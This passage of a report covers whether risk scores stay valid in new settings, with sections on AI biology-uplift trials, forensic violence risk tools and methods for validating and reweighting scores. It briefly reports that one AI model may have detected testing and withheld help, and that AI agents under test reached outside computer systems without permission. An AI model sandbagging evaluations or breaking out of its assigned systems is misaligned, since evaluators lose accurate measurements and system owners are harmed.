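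AI seems to help much more with biology problems on a screen than with laboratory work. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The people, tasks and measures of success differed from those in the laboratory, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.42 doesn't cleanly measure what benchmarks miss. But the laboratory participants' accounts are consistent with AI helping less there. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

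Novices also had trouble using the AI well. Zhang found that models working alone often did better than novices who used them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the AI. Heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells, which suggests that access wasn't the only thing limiting them.

The trial covers mid-2025 models, and newer ones may help more, especially as people become more practised at using them. It provides little evidence about expert teams. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so even the successful participants hadn't shown that they could run a whole project. Because completion rates were low, the main comparison had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore poor evidence that AI gives no help, though it is better evidence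 that benchmark scores can't replace tests with people.

### Predicting help from benchmark scores

A trial like that takes months, and developers release new models in the meantime. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using old trials to predict the results for new models. They define uplift as a ratio,

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

and would predict it from benchmark scores with a regression:

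U = β₀ + β₁ × (benchmark 1) + β₂ × (benchmark 2) + …

Researchers would estimate the β values from models that have been through human trials, then use them to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. They would run new human trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set limit.

Suppose trials of two older models found an uplift of 1.2 at a benchmark score of 40 and 1.6 at a score of 60. A line through these results rises by 0.02 per point, so it predicts an uplift of 2.0 for a new model that scores 80. This assumes that each extra point adds as much practical help as before. If the new model can watch a user's hands through a camera and correct mistakes, the true uplift might be 3.0. If it gained its extra points by learning obscure facts, the uplift might still be 1.6. The benchmark score is 80 in every case, so the score alone can't reveal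 a change in the relationship between score and uplift, written earlier as P(Y given X).

In Anthropic's own trials, uplift rose from 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, according to Anterola and colleagues' review, while the virology score rose from about 35% to 38%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher again, at about 42%, but Anthropic judged it slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 in the trial. The samples were small and the uplift figures had no confidence intervals, so the reversal may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have detected that it was being tested and given less help than it could.

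Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome such as survival. *SurroPilot* (2026) cites cancer studies in which the link between the two varied substantially between molecular subgroups of patients. Those studies illustrate why a relationship that holds on average may fail for a new group, but they can't show how often such a link will change for AI.

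The trial results used to fit the regression would also be very noisy. If two more people with AI and two fewer without it had finished Hong and colleagues' core tasks, the uplift would have been 1.97 instead of 0.79. A handful of such trials is too few to fit a regression on several benchmarks, particularly because AI models tend to improve on all of them together. The uplift ratio would also fall as free AI tools became part of ordinary internet use, because the comparison group would perform better.

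Researchers can't ethically ask people to build a weapon, so they have to use safe tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, which adds another inference between a score and actual harm. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that a safe task predicts performance on other, similar tasks, and they give an R² above 0.25 on new data as an example of a minimum. An R² of 0.25 leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained, which seems a weak basis for declaring a model safe.

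The regression looks more useful for deciding which models to test first than for exempting models from testing. Human trials can sometimes rule out large effects even when they can't measure small ones. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that might concern safety researchers. The upper limit of 2.62 in the laboratory trial makes an effect that large unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models on similar tasks. But doubling a substantial chance of success can matter more than multiplying a tiny one by five, so the threshold for concern should depend on the baseline, the number of people likely to try and the harm they could do.

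### Harm without an attacker

All these calculations start with a person who wants to cause harm. But in 2026, AI agents under test reached real computer systems without permission, as in the attack on Hugging Face. No criminal was attempting anything in such a case, so N would be zero in a misuse calculation, and the expected harm would be zero too. A safety score now needs to predict harm from an agent's own actions as well as harm by people who use AI.

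The formula can still work if its terms change. N could be the number of times a developer runs an agent with access to tools, and P the chance that the agent leaves its assigned systems and breaks into others. Hacking benchmarks measure whether the agent could break in, but not how often it would try. Suppose two models have the same hacking score and each completes 50,000 runs. If one leaves its assigned systems in 1 in 10,000 runs and the other in 1 in 100, the first does so 5 times and the second 500 times.

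A safeguard against misuse may also do nothing about this kind of harm. Anterola and colleagues calculate that only keeping a model inside the company clearly reduces expected harm to an acceptable level. That is reasonable if the danger comes from customers, but these agents were running in tests, where checks on customers could not have stopped them.

SaferAI's researchers want their method to cover loss of control over AI as well as misuse, but so far they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks by people. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no AI-free baseline to subtract. Loss-of-control incidents may be easier to count than misuse, though, because developers can record how many times they run an agent and how often it acts outside its permitted limits. They could publish an incident rate from those records, whereas nobody knows how many criminal attacks have failed.

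## Do scores predict better than structured judgement?

Fixed scores predict violence and reoffending better than unaided expert opinion, and about as well as structured judgement. But the studies behind those findings weren't designed to test which method stays valid longer when the construct or the outcome changes.

### Meehl's case for fixed rules

An expert who predicts what someone will do has to collect facts and then combine them. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl argued that experts should leave the combining to an equation or a table. He reviewed 20 studies, and in all but one the equation or table was about as accurate as the clinician or more accurate (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021, *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?*).

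A rule gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, and its weights can be based on recorded outcomes. A clinician may give one patient's drinking much more weight than the next patient's, and seldom learns how earlier predictions turned out.

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) compared 136 studies in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Mechanical methods were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In more than half, clinicians came close or did better. The studies covered many kinds of prediction about health and behaviour, so the 10% is not an estimate for violence in particular.

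Meehl allowed an exception, now known as the broken leg. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, and then you learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no item for broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data, so it would be silly to stick with its prediction.

The exception applies less often than it seems to. Suppose a rule correctly predicts whether someone will reoffend for 700 of 1,000 people, and an assessor reverses its prediction for 100 of them. If she chooses those 100 no better than at random, she corrects about 30 errors and makes about 70 new ones. To break even, she has to choose people for whom the rule is wrong half the time. Knowing that someone has a broken leg easily meets that standard, but a bad feeling after an interview probably doesn't.

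### How an assessor makes a structured judgement

The HCR-20 is a list of 20 risk factors for violence, which clinicians use mainly with psychiatric patients and prisoners. Ten concern the person's history, five their current mental state and behaviour, and five the circumstances they will face. Acklin and Velasquez (2021), in *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, list the general steps of the method. Applied to the HCR-20, they look like this:

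1. Start from the fixed list of factors, such as earlier violence or poor insight into an illness.
2. Gather information from files and interviews, and rate whether each factor is present.
3. Decide how relevant each factor is to this person's violence.
4. Develop an explanation of why the person has been violent and might be again.
5. Plan how to manage the risk.
6. Report a summary judgement, usually low, moderate or high.

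The fourth step is the least like an actuarial score. Assessors are meant to "tell a story about an individual" that brings the separate facts together, according to the manual for the third edition, quoted in *The Association Between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk Ratings* (Chevalier, 2017).

Two men might have the same item ratings, including for a history of violence and a drinking problem. The first has attacked people only when drunk, and he is moving to a staffed hostel that bans alcohol. The second has attacked people both drunk and sober. An assessor could rate the first man as moderate risk and the second as high risk, but adding up the item ratings would give both men the same total.

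The list of factors keeps assessors from relying on irrelevant facts or forgetting important ones. But assessors still decide for themselves how to combine the facts, which was the step Meehl objected to. Acklin and Velasquez note that critics still make this objection.

### Scores against unaided opinion

For a long time, the evidence that scores beat unaided opinion was weaker than its reputation suggested. Viljoen's team found nine earlier reviews that compared structured with unstructured predictions of offending, but none was mainly about that comparison. The 46 underlying studies of unaided judgement covered 11,174 people. Nearly two-thirds of the studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had a high risk of bias.

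In 19 of the 46, researchers inferred the expert's judgement from a legal decision instead of measuring it, for instance by assuming the expert thought anyone recommended for release was low-risk. A hospital can recommend release for other reasons, so some of the "errors" may not have been predictions. The comparison could also favour the scores, because most of the statistical models had never been tested on a second sample. Researchers filled in all the structured assessments, while working professionals made most of the unstructured ones.

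The same research group then made the direct comparison that had been missing. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments?* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) included only studies that tested both methods, 31 in all, with 45,673 risk judgements. Total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unaided judgement. The result held after the researchers allowed for risk of bias, and across different populations, settings and ways of measuring the outcome.

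The comparison is good evidence against relying on unaided opinion. It is weaker evidence about structured judgement, because it used the tools' total scores and not an expert's final rating.

### Scores against structured judgement

Reviews that compare actuarial scores with structured judgement mostly find similar accuracy. *Performance Indicators of the Structured Professional Judgment Approach for Assessing Risk for Violence to Others* (Guy, 2008) found neither clearly more accurate in 44 samples where researchers had tested both. Chevalier reports that, across the wider set of studies, the average AUC was .71 for structured judgement and .68 for actuarial tools. But Guy had averaged the results for the final rating and for the sum of the items, so the .71 does not measure judgement alone.

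A 2009 meta-analysis by Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found that actuarial scores predicted reoffending best, followed by structured judgement and then unaided opinion. It covered 118 studies and more than 45,000 people convicted of sexual offences, according to *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism in Online Versus Contact Child Sexual Offending*. Chevalier gives its results as standardised differences, which convert to an AUC of roughly .68 for actuarial tools predicting sexual reoffending and .63 for final ratings on the SVR-20, a structured guide to sexual violence. Adding up the SVR-20's items predicted as well as the actuarial tools did, so the weakness in that analysis was the final judgement, not the list of factors.

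Neither review came from a neutral party. Hanson co-developed Static-99, and Guy's two main supervisors, Kevin Douglas and Stephen Hart, co-wrote the HCR-20. Both results could still be right, but these ties are a reason to look for other evidence.

The other evidence is mixed. Ryland (2025) covers 29 studies of tools that police use, with more than 256,000 people in total. The average AUC was 0.67, and actuarial tools did better than structured judgement. Studies led by a tool's developers reported notably better results than independent ones. In child protection and welfare, however, *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health and Well-Being* found that structured judgement outperformed actuarial tools. Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment tools versus actuarial instruments* describes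 another meta-analysis, in which the type of tool made no significant difference.

Single studies can favour either side. Palo Alto University's *When Assessing Sexual Violence, Guided Clinical Decision Making Can Outperform Algorithms* reports on a study that compared this guided approach with two actuarial tools, using 100 men whom researchers followed for ten years after treatment. That sample is far too small to outweigh the reviews.

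*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) is the best summary of the evidence on patients leaving secure psychiatric hospitals. It covers 50 studies of 36 tools, with 10,460 patients in 12 countries. Its estimate of how well the tools predicted violent reoffending combines only independent tests with more than 100 patients.

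| Tool | Type | Tests | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCR-20, version 2 | Structured judgement | 9 | 0.69 | 0.65–0.72 |
| The HCR-20's ten historical items alone | Sum of items | 3 | 0.72 | 0.65–0.79 |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide | Actuarial | 4 | 0.69 | 0.63–0.75 |
| Static-99 | Actuarial, for sexual reoffending | 4 | 0.64 | 0.53–0.73 |

The HCR-20 and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide performed equally well, although they were tested on different patients. Static-99 performed worst, which isn't surprising, since its developers designed it for another outcome. The historical items alone did no worse than the whole HCR-20, so these results don't show that the items about a patient's current state improve the ranking. Those items may still be useful for deciding on treatment.

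These averages come from poor studies. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 at high risk of bias, and only one reported calibration. Almost all of this evidence is therefore about ranking, the part of predictive validity that tends to hold when base rates change.

### What the final rating adds

Comparing two different tools mixes the effect of judgement with the effect of different items. Chevalier avoided this problem by comparing experts' final ratings with the sum of the same items, in 69 samples with 10,871 people. The average AUC was .701 for the ratings and .698 for the sums. The difference was statistically significant in only eight of the samples.

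Individual studies varied a lot around that average. In one Dutch study of the HCR-20, the final rating had an AUC of .86 and the sum only .59, but in some other samples the sum predicted much better than the final rating.

The final ratings contained information that the total scores did not, although the two appear to predict about equally well on average. When Chevalier put both into one statistical model, a higher final rating was associated with 1.96 times the odds of the outcome among people with the same total. If that ratio applies to one step on the rating scale, and people rated moderate have a 20% chance of violence, then people with the same total who are rated high have a 33% chance.

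A rating of low, moderate or high is also much coarser than a total out of 40, and coarser scales rank people somewhat less accurately, as PATTERN does when only its four risk levels are used. If a three-level rating predicts as well as the full total, the assessors must have made up for that loss by noticing something the items don't cover.

Published results may exaggerate this benefit because, as Chevalier points out, researchers could be more inclined to report whether ratings add something when they find that they do. She asked the original researchers for unpublished results to reduce this problem, but those with positive results may also have been more likely to reply.

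### What overrides take away

Some actuarial tools let assessors override the calculated risk level. The form for the YLS/CMI, a tool for young people who have offended, includes the broken-leg exception by allowing an override when the assessor thinks the case has unusual features.

Letting assessors override a risk score doesn't seem to improve its predictions. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use in structured risk assessments* (2025) brought together 21 studies of eight tools. In the studies that analysed overridden cases separately, the AUC was .674 with the original risk level (95% interval .638 to .711) and .593 after the override (.540 to .646). In these cases, overrides removed nearly half of the score's advantage over chance. Assessors also used overrides frequently, although the exceptional facts that would justify one should be rare.

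Oddly, expert ratings add information when experts make them with the HCR-20 but remove it when experts override an actuarial score. One difference is that in structured judgement the assessor works through every factor and explains the violence before choosing a risk level, whereas an override can rest on a single worrying detail. An override may also reflect the consequences of a mistake rather than a prediction. If an official raises a man's risk level because a mistake about him would be front-page news, the decision could be sensible and still lower the AUC.

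The studies may also differ in who made the judgements. In the older literature that Viljoen's team examined, researchers made every structured rating, with time and no pressure from a court. Ratings by busy staff might be more like overrides. Until someone compares structured judgement with overrides under the same conditions, it is safer to use structured judgement as a complete method than to add discretion to a finished score.

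### Does judgement hold up better after a change?

A formula that predicts cinema visits may be wrong about a professor with a broken leg, but if the town's only cinema closes, it will be wrong about everybody. Overruling the formula for one person at a time would be a slow way to discover that. A construct change is more like the closure than the broken leg. Judgement could help if experts learn of the change before anyone has enough data to refit the formula.

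None of the reviews above compares scores with structured judgement before and after a change in the construct or the outcome. Viljoen and colleagues come closest, with their finding that tools predict better than unaided opinion across different outcome measures. But the studies they compared used different measures from the start, and the tools were compared with unaided opinion, not structured judgement.

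The invented prison cases suggest that whether scores predict better than structured judgement depends on what changes. When the police began recording minor incidents they used to ignore, the score rose for people who were no more dangerous. Judgement is most likely to do better than the score here, because an assessor who reads the file can see that a new entry is about shouting in a car park and give it little weight.

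When the odds of reoffending halved in every risk band, nothing in any individual's file had changed. An assessor could adjust only by learning about the overall fall, and a score's developer could use the same information to update its probabilities. Assessors using structured judgement usually don't state a probability, so they avoid stating a wrong one. That isn't much protection, since a judge who reads "high risk" still has to imagine a probability, which may be ten years out of date.

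Some evidence suggests that experts use base rates when they have them. An older meta-analysis found a smaller gap in accuracy between clinicians and statistical methods when the clinicians knew how common the outcome was. Giving assessors up-to-date rates may therefore be a simple way to improve their judgements, although the finding covers many kinds of clinical judgement.

Feedback seems to matter even more. Viljoen's 2021 review describes an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which untrained people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants and predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Participants learned after each of their 50 predictions whether they were right. When Lin and other researchers ran a similar experiment without feedback, risk tools did significantly better than people. Real assessors seldom get feedback. After a change they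 have to wait for new outcomes, just as a score's developer does, and their old experience may mislead them in the meantime.

The nearest real test applied risk tools developed in the West to boys in Singapore. Chu, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing Youth Who Sexually Offended*, followed 104 boys for an average of about four and a half years. Three psychologists scored them from files on three tools, without knowing who had reoffended. One tool, the ERASOR, predicted new sexual offences both as a structured judgement and as a simple sum of items. The other two, which the psychologists used only as sums, had limited value for predicting those offences.

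The sum of the ERASOR's items also predicted reoffending in Singapore, so the items probably explain most of the tool's success there, rather than the judgement behind the final rating. Only the final rating predicted how soon a boy would reoffend, but the sample was too small to make much of this. In another Singaporean group 11.5% reoffended sexually, and at that rate the comparison would depend on about 12 reoffenders.

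The psychologists also disagreed about the ratings. Their agreement was .43 for the ERASOR's final rating and .77 for the total on one of the other tools, where 1 is perfect agreement. They had less experience with the ERASOR, which may explain part of the gap. A method that relies on experts to notice a change needs them to notice the same one, and they may not agree on what has changed in a new setting.

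People also expect judgement to cope better with missing information. Laake, Roaldset and colleagues (2026), in *"Don't know" scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth*, studied 517 young people admitted to psychiatric units and residential care in Norway. At admission, staff couldn't assess whether some of them lacked empathy, and 17.4% of this group went on to violence or threats, compared with 6.5% of those whom staff judged not to lack empathy. A thoughtful assessor might treat "don't know" as a warning, which is lost in a formula that counts it as "no".

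But a developer can give "don't know" its own points, as the researchers had done in earlier studies of the same tool. Only the empathy item remained significant after they accounted for sex and type of institution, so a developer would need more data to justify the points. Much of what assessors notice can become an item in the next version of a score. The lasting advantage of judgement would then be how quickly assessors adapt, which nobody has measured.

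### Violent radicalisation

Experts have already chosen structured judgement over scores in at least one field where the construct keeps changing. Police, prisons and psychologists assess whether people might commit violence for a political or religious cause. When Hassan, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues (2022) planned their systematic review of the tools for this, *Are tools that assess risk of violent radicalization fit for purpose?*, every tool in operational use was a structured judgement, including the VERA-2R, the TRAP-18 and the ERG 22+.

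Hassan and colleagues list five common objections to scoring this risk.

- Research on risk factors is too thin to show what belongs on the list.
- Much of it looks for what attackers have in common, without checking whether people who never attacked anyone have the same traits.
- Very few people reoffend, so it is hard to test any prediction.
- Adopting extreme ideas, joining a violent group and carrying out an attack are different outcomes, and they may have different predictors.
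- Risk may not add up across factors as it does for ordinary crime.

The first four problems affect judgement just as much. If nobody knows which factors matter, an expert who rates them on a form doesn't know either. Low base rates also produce false alarms however the assessor combines the facts. Suppose 10 of 10,000 people would carry out an attack, and an assessment flags 8 of them along with 10% of everyone else. Of the 1,007 people flagged, more than 99% would never have attacked anyone.

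Hassan and colleagues cite later research in which additional risk factors improved the prediction of attacks. These results count against the fifth objection, that factors work only in certain combinations. If that objection were true, adding up the factors would be the wrong rule, which would favour judgement. A meta-analysis also found that similar factors predicted radical attitudes and radical violence, and that psychological traits familiar from research on ordinary violence mattered more than social background. Those findings weaken the case that this risk is too unusual to score.

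Structured judgement can also go out of date, because its list of factors comes from research at a particular time. Much of the early research was about jihadist groups, and Hassan and colleagues warn that tools written ten years earlier may rest on evidence that newer work on other movements has called into question. An assessor can give an outdated factor less weight, but she can't rate a factor that isn't on the form unless she looks for it.

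A 2016 review found no studies testing whether these tools predicted later violence, so we can't tell from this field whether judgement works better than scores. For some of the tools, the only evidence was on whether raters agreed and whether the items looked sensible. Hassan and colleagues expected more research to have appeared since then. Structured judgement became standard in this field without evidence that it predicted well, mainly because people had good reasons to doubt that scores would.

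### Judgement about AI systems

AI developers are in a similar position, because few harms have been recorded and what they measure can change with each generation of models. They publish system cards, which describe a new model's tests and the safety decisions based on them. OpenAI's process resembles structured judgement, with fixed risk categories and an advisory group, and Anthropic's newer policy also relies on judgement.

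Some of the decisions described earlier were in effect overrides. OpenAI rated GPT-5 above a threshold as a precaution, and Anthropic read its own policy in a way that kept Claude Opus 4.7 below one. Outsiders have more reason to ask for evidence when an override keeps a model below a threshold, because that saves the company trouble, while putting a model above one costs it money.

Overrides have a poor record in criminal justice, but those studies tested overrides of scores that researchers had fitted to thousands of outcomes, so they don't show that these decisions were wrong. Thresholds in safety policies haven't been fitted to outcomes in this way, so overriding one may lose less accuracy. But the developers' judgements haven't been checked against outcomes either, and a company can't check them if it never logs what its advisory group expected.

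Forecasting panels have a track record because participants commit to a number before the result is known. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and experienced forecasters when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The typical specialist said 2030 and the typical forecaster said 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

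The experts expected too little of AI on a test, but too much of novices using AI in the laboratory trial. Raising both forecasts to correct for underestimating AI would have made the second one worse.

Language models can misjudge a new kind of system just as human experts can, and some underrated the first reasoning models.

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system matched a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. With stronger safeguards on AI models and on companies that make DNA to order, the estimate fell back to 0.4%.

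Most of the specialists thought that AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but further testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. They were seriously wrong about the timing, but this doesn't refute their 1.5% estimate, which was of the risk once AI had the ability, whenever that happened. The specialists used judgement to link ability to risk, as did the experts who turned Cybench results into probabilities, because no one could fit that link from data.

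Checking that link against events would take a very long time. If the true risk is 0.3% a year, there is a 97% chance of ten years without such an epidemic, and if it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%.

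## How can one check whether a score transports, and repair it?

A score transports if it stays accurate in a target population that differs from its development population. Evaluators can check this in five steps, and only step 4 needs outcomes from the target population.

| Step | Data it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Count the cases that a new definition reclassifies | Records detailed enough to apply both definitions to the same cases |
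| 2. Measure how different the two populations are | Indicators for individual cases in both |
| 3. Test whether each item works alike in both | Item-by-item results from both, with some items in common |
| 4. Validate the score | Scores and later outcomes in the target population |
| 5. If those outcomes are missing, reweight old data | Indicators from both populations and outcomes from the development population |

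The early steps take little effort, and they help explain the results of a later validation. For example, a fall in AUC is no reason to replace a score if step 2 has already shown that the new cases are simply harder to tell apart.

### Step 1: count the cases that change class

The evaluator applies the old and new definitions to every case in one set of records and counts the cases that gain or lose the outcome. Comparing only the totals can miss many of these changes. In the sepsis records, the total rose by only 7%, but 7,749 patients changed status.

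The evaluator can next look at the scores of the reclassified cases. In Case B of the invented prison example, the service began to count missed appointments as reoffending. This reclassified 10% of the non-reoffenders in every band, so the score cannot pick out the added cases. The evaluator can work out from the counts alone how far the AUC will fall.

If the records lack the detail needed for a full recount, staff can code a sample under both definitions. If 10 of 100 files sampled from one band change classification, the true share in that band is estimated at about 5% to 18%, which is enough to show that the change matters.

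The same method works for indicators. In Case C, where police began to record minor incidents, coding a few hundred new files under the old recording rules would reveal the problem years before any outcomes were known.

### Step 2: measure how different the populations are

When two populations differ in many ways at once, a list of averages doesn't show how much they differ overall. *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) proposes summarizing the differences in a single number. The method pools the cases from both populations and fits a logistic regression that predicts which population each case came from. The AUC of this "membership model" is near 0.5 if the populations are hard to tell apart and approaches 1 as they become easier to distinguish.

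They tried the method on a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in the leg, from a blood test and seven other facts about the patient. The intercept in the table is the shift in log odds that makes the average prediction match the observed rate of thrombosis, with the slope held at 1.

| Patients | Membership AUC | Diagnostic AUC | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, primary care (1,295) | | 0.79 | 0 | 1 |
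| Primary care (791) | 0.56 | 0.76 | −0.52 | 0.90 |
| Primary care (1,028) | 0.71 | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.88 |
| Secondary care (1,756) | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 1.12 |

The 791 patients were almost indistinguishable from the development patients, yet the model overstated their risk. Correcting this took a shift of −0.52, which cuts everyone's odds by about 40%. The least similar sample needed almost no shift. A membership model therefore measures how demanding a validation study is, but can't predict whether the score will pass. If a score does well only in samples like the 791 patients, its developers have shown that the result can be repeated, which is weaker than showing that the score transports.

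The prison example shows the limitation. A membership model that uses only the risk bands has an AUC of 0.77 when the mix of people changes, although every band's probability is still right. In Case A, where the odds of reoffending halve, its AUC is 0.50, although the old probabilities predict almost twice as many events as occur. Debray and colleagues include the outcome in the membership model when they have it, but in Case A that raises the AUC only to 0.53.

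Evaluators can also compare the spread of the predictions in the target population with that in the development data. If the predicted log odds vary more in the target population, the score should rank people better there, as it did in the two less similar thrombosis samples. Evaluators often can't get the development data, so Debray and colleagues ask developers to publish the mean and standard deviation of those log odds.

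### Step 3: test whether the items work alike

When scores rise, a membership model can't tell whether the people changed or the items did. To separate the two, an evaluator compares people from both populations who match on the rest of the test. If matched people still get different results on one item, psychometricians call this differential item functioning. For a yes-or-no item, the usual check is to fit

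logit(chance of "yes") = b₀ + b₁ × score on the other items + b₂ × group

where group is 0 for the development population and 1 for the target population. If b₂ is far from zero, the item no longer means what it did. A further term that multiplies the score by the group shows whether the item has also become better or worse at separating high scorers from low ones.

Suppose one item in the prison score is "any recorded minor incident". Among people with the same age and serious convictions, 20% had such an entry before the police changed their practice and 45% have one now. The log odds of having an entry have risen by about 1.2, which suggests that record-keeping has changed. The size of the shift matters more than its statistical significance, since testing ten unchanged items at the 5% level will flag at least one about 40% of the time.

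The comparison works only if the other items have kept their meaning. The evaluator can use items they trust to stay the same as anchor items, which also put two different tests on one scale. Suppose an old and a new exam share five questions. The evaluator fits an item response theory model separately to the group that took each exam and sets each group's average ability to zero.

| Anchor item | Difficulty, old group | Difficulty, new group | Drop |
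|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.8 | 0.8 |
| B | −0.5 | −1.3 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| E | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

Questions A to D each look 0.8 units easier for the new group, so the new group is probably 0.8 units more able. Adding 0.8 to each new test-taker's ability puts everyone on the old scale. Question E looks 2.0 units easier, perhaps because somebody leaked it. If the evaluator included question E in the average, the new group would seem 1.04 units more able.

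If all five questions had leaked and become 2.0 units easier, none would stand out from the others, and the evaluator would attribute the whole difference to ability. The evaluator therefore needs some evidence from outside the data to support the choice of anchors, such as a record that nobody has published the questions.

This approach works better for ability tests and clinical ratings than for a score like Static-99R. A man's age and whether his victim was a stranger help to predict reoffending, but they are not effects of one hidden trait, so there is no reason to expect them to be correlated. For such items, coding the same files under both sets of rules is the safer test.

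### Step 4: validate on new outcomes

Once outcomes arrive, the evaluator can calculate the observed-to-expected ratio, the AUC and the calibration line. The usual difficulty is getting enough outcomes. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients, of whom about 43 got worse. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the estimated true risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across the studies.

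A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without, which would mean 233 patients for this model. Riley and colleagues instead calculate the sample size from the precision the evaluator wants. Estimating the AUC to within about 0.05 takes 347 patients. Estimating the calibration slope to within 0.15 takes 949, of whom 408 would have the outcome. A study can therefore be large enough to confirm that a score ranks people well but too small to show that its probabilities are wrong, which may be one reason calibration so often goes unreported.

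In the prison example, if the true slope were 1, a sample of 1,000 people with 115 events would usually give an estimate between about 0.8 and 1.2. That is precise enough to detect the slope of 0.6 in Case B but not a slope of 0.9.

### Step 5: reweight old data when outcomes are missing

An agency may need an answer before it has any outcomes in the target population. Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, show how to estimate a score's performance from old outcomes. Each old case gets a weight:

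weight = Pr(target population given X) / Pr(development population given X)

X stands for the indicators, and both probabilities come from a membership model that this time leaves out the outcome. Old cases that resemble the target population get more weight.

When the prison's mix of people changes from 600, 300 and 100 in the three bands to 100, 600 and 300, the weights are 1/6, 2 and 3. Weighting changes the event counts in the old data from 30, 45 and 40 to 5, 90 and 120. These add up to 215, the number of events that occur in the new population. The weights also correct measures of error. The average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome was 0.091 in the old population, and weighting raises it to 0.153, the correct value for the new population.

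The method needs two assumptions:

- People with the same indicators have the same chance of the outcome in both populations.
- Every kind of case in the target population could also have turned up in the development population.

An evaluator can partly check the second assumption by looking for extreme weights. If two old cases represent 100 new ones, the result depends almost entirely on those two. Testing the first assumption requires outcomes from the target population.

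In simulations where both assumptions held, a correctly specified model had a true error of 45.8 in the target population. Estimates of that error from the old data were 22.5 without weights and 45.8 with them. Steingrimsson and colleagues also used the weights to refit models. For a model that wrongly fitted a straight line to a curve, refitting reduced the true error from 66.3 to 58.0. For the correctly specified model, it raised the error slightly, from 45.8 to 46.2. Real scores are rarely correctly specified, so weighted refitting will often help.

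### When no weights can work

Whether the first assumption is reasonable depends on why the populations differ. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim devised selection diagrams to work this out. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an extra node, S, has arrows to whatever differs between the populations. In these diagrams, X is the score, Y is the outcome and θ is the hidden propensity to reoffend.

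| Change | Diagram | Does weighting by X work? |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of people changes | S → X → Y | Yes |
| The outcome becomes rarer (A) or wider (B) | X → Y ← S | No |
| The records change (C) | S → X ← θ → Y | No |

Weighting by X works if people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whichever population they come from. That is true in the top row, because S affects Y only through X. In Cases A and B, S affects Y directly, so two people with the same score but from different populations have different chances of the outcome.

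Case C is less obvious because S has no effect on the outcome. A high score in this case can come from a high propensity to reoffend or from fuller records. In the new population, fuller records explain some of the high scores, so a high score is weaker evidence of danger. Weighting the old data to match the new bands would predict 182.5 events, but 115 occur.

Measuring more variables sometimes solves the problem. Suppose reoffending fell in Case A because more people now get a hostel place on release. If the old records show who had a place, the evaluator can include hostel places in the weights, even though the score doesn't use them. If nobody recorded who had a place, or there were no hostels before, no weights can recover the answer. The diagram also depends on someone's judgement about what changed, and if that judgement is wrong, the diagram can make a bad reweighting look justified.

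An evaluator who doubts the first assumption can use a sensitivity analysis to see how much the result depends on it. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) addresses this problem. With the prison's new mix, weighting predicts 215 events. If the odds of reoffending were half as high in the new population, there would be about 126, and if they were twice as high, about 337. A decision that would be the same anywhere in that range doesn't have to wait for outcomes.

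### Repairs, from least to most

Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Developing clinical prediction models*, distinguish recalibrating a model, re-estimating some of its weights and adding new predictors. Bigger repairs estimate more numbers from the new data, so they need more outcomes and are more likely to fit noise. It makes sense to start small:

1. **New intercept.** This suits a score that is wrong on average but has about the right spread.
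2. **New intercept and slope.** This suits a score whose predictions are also too extreme or too close together.
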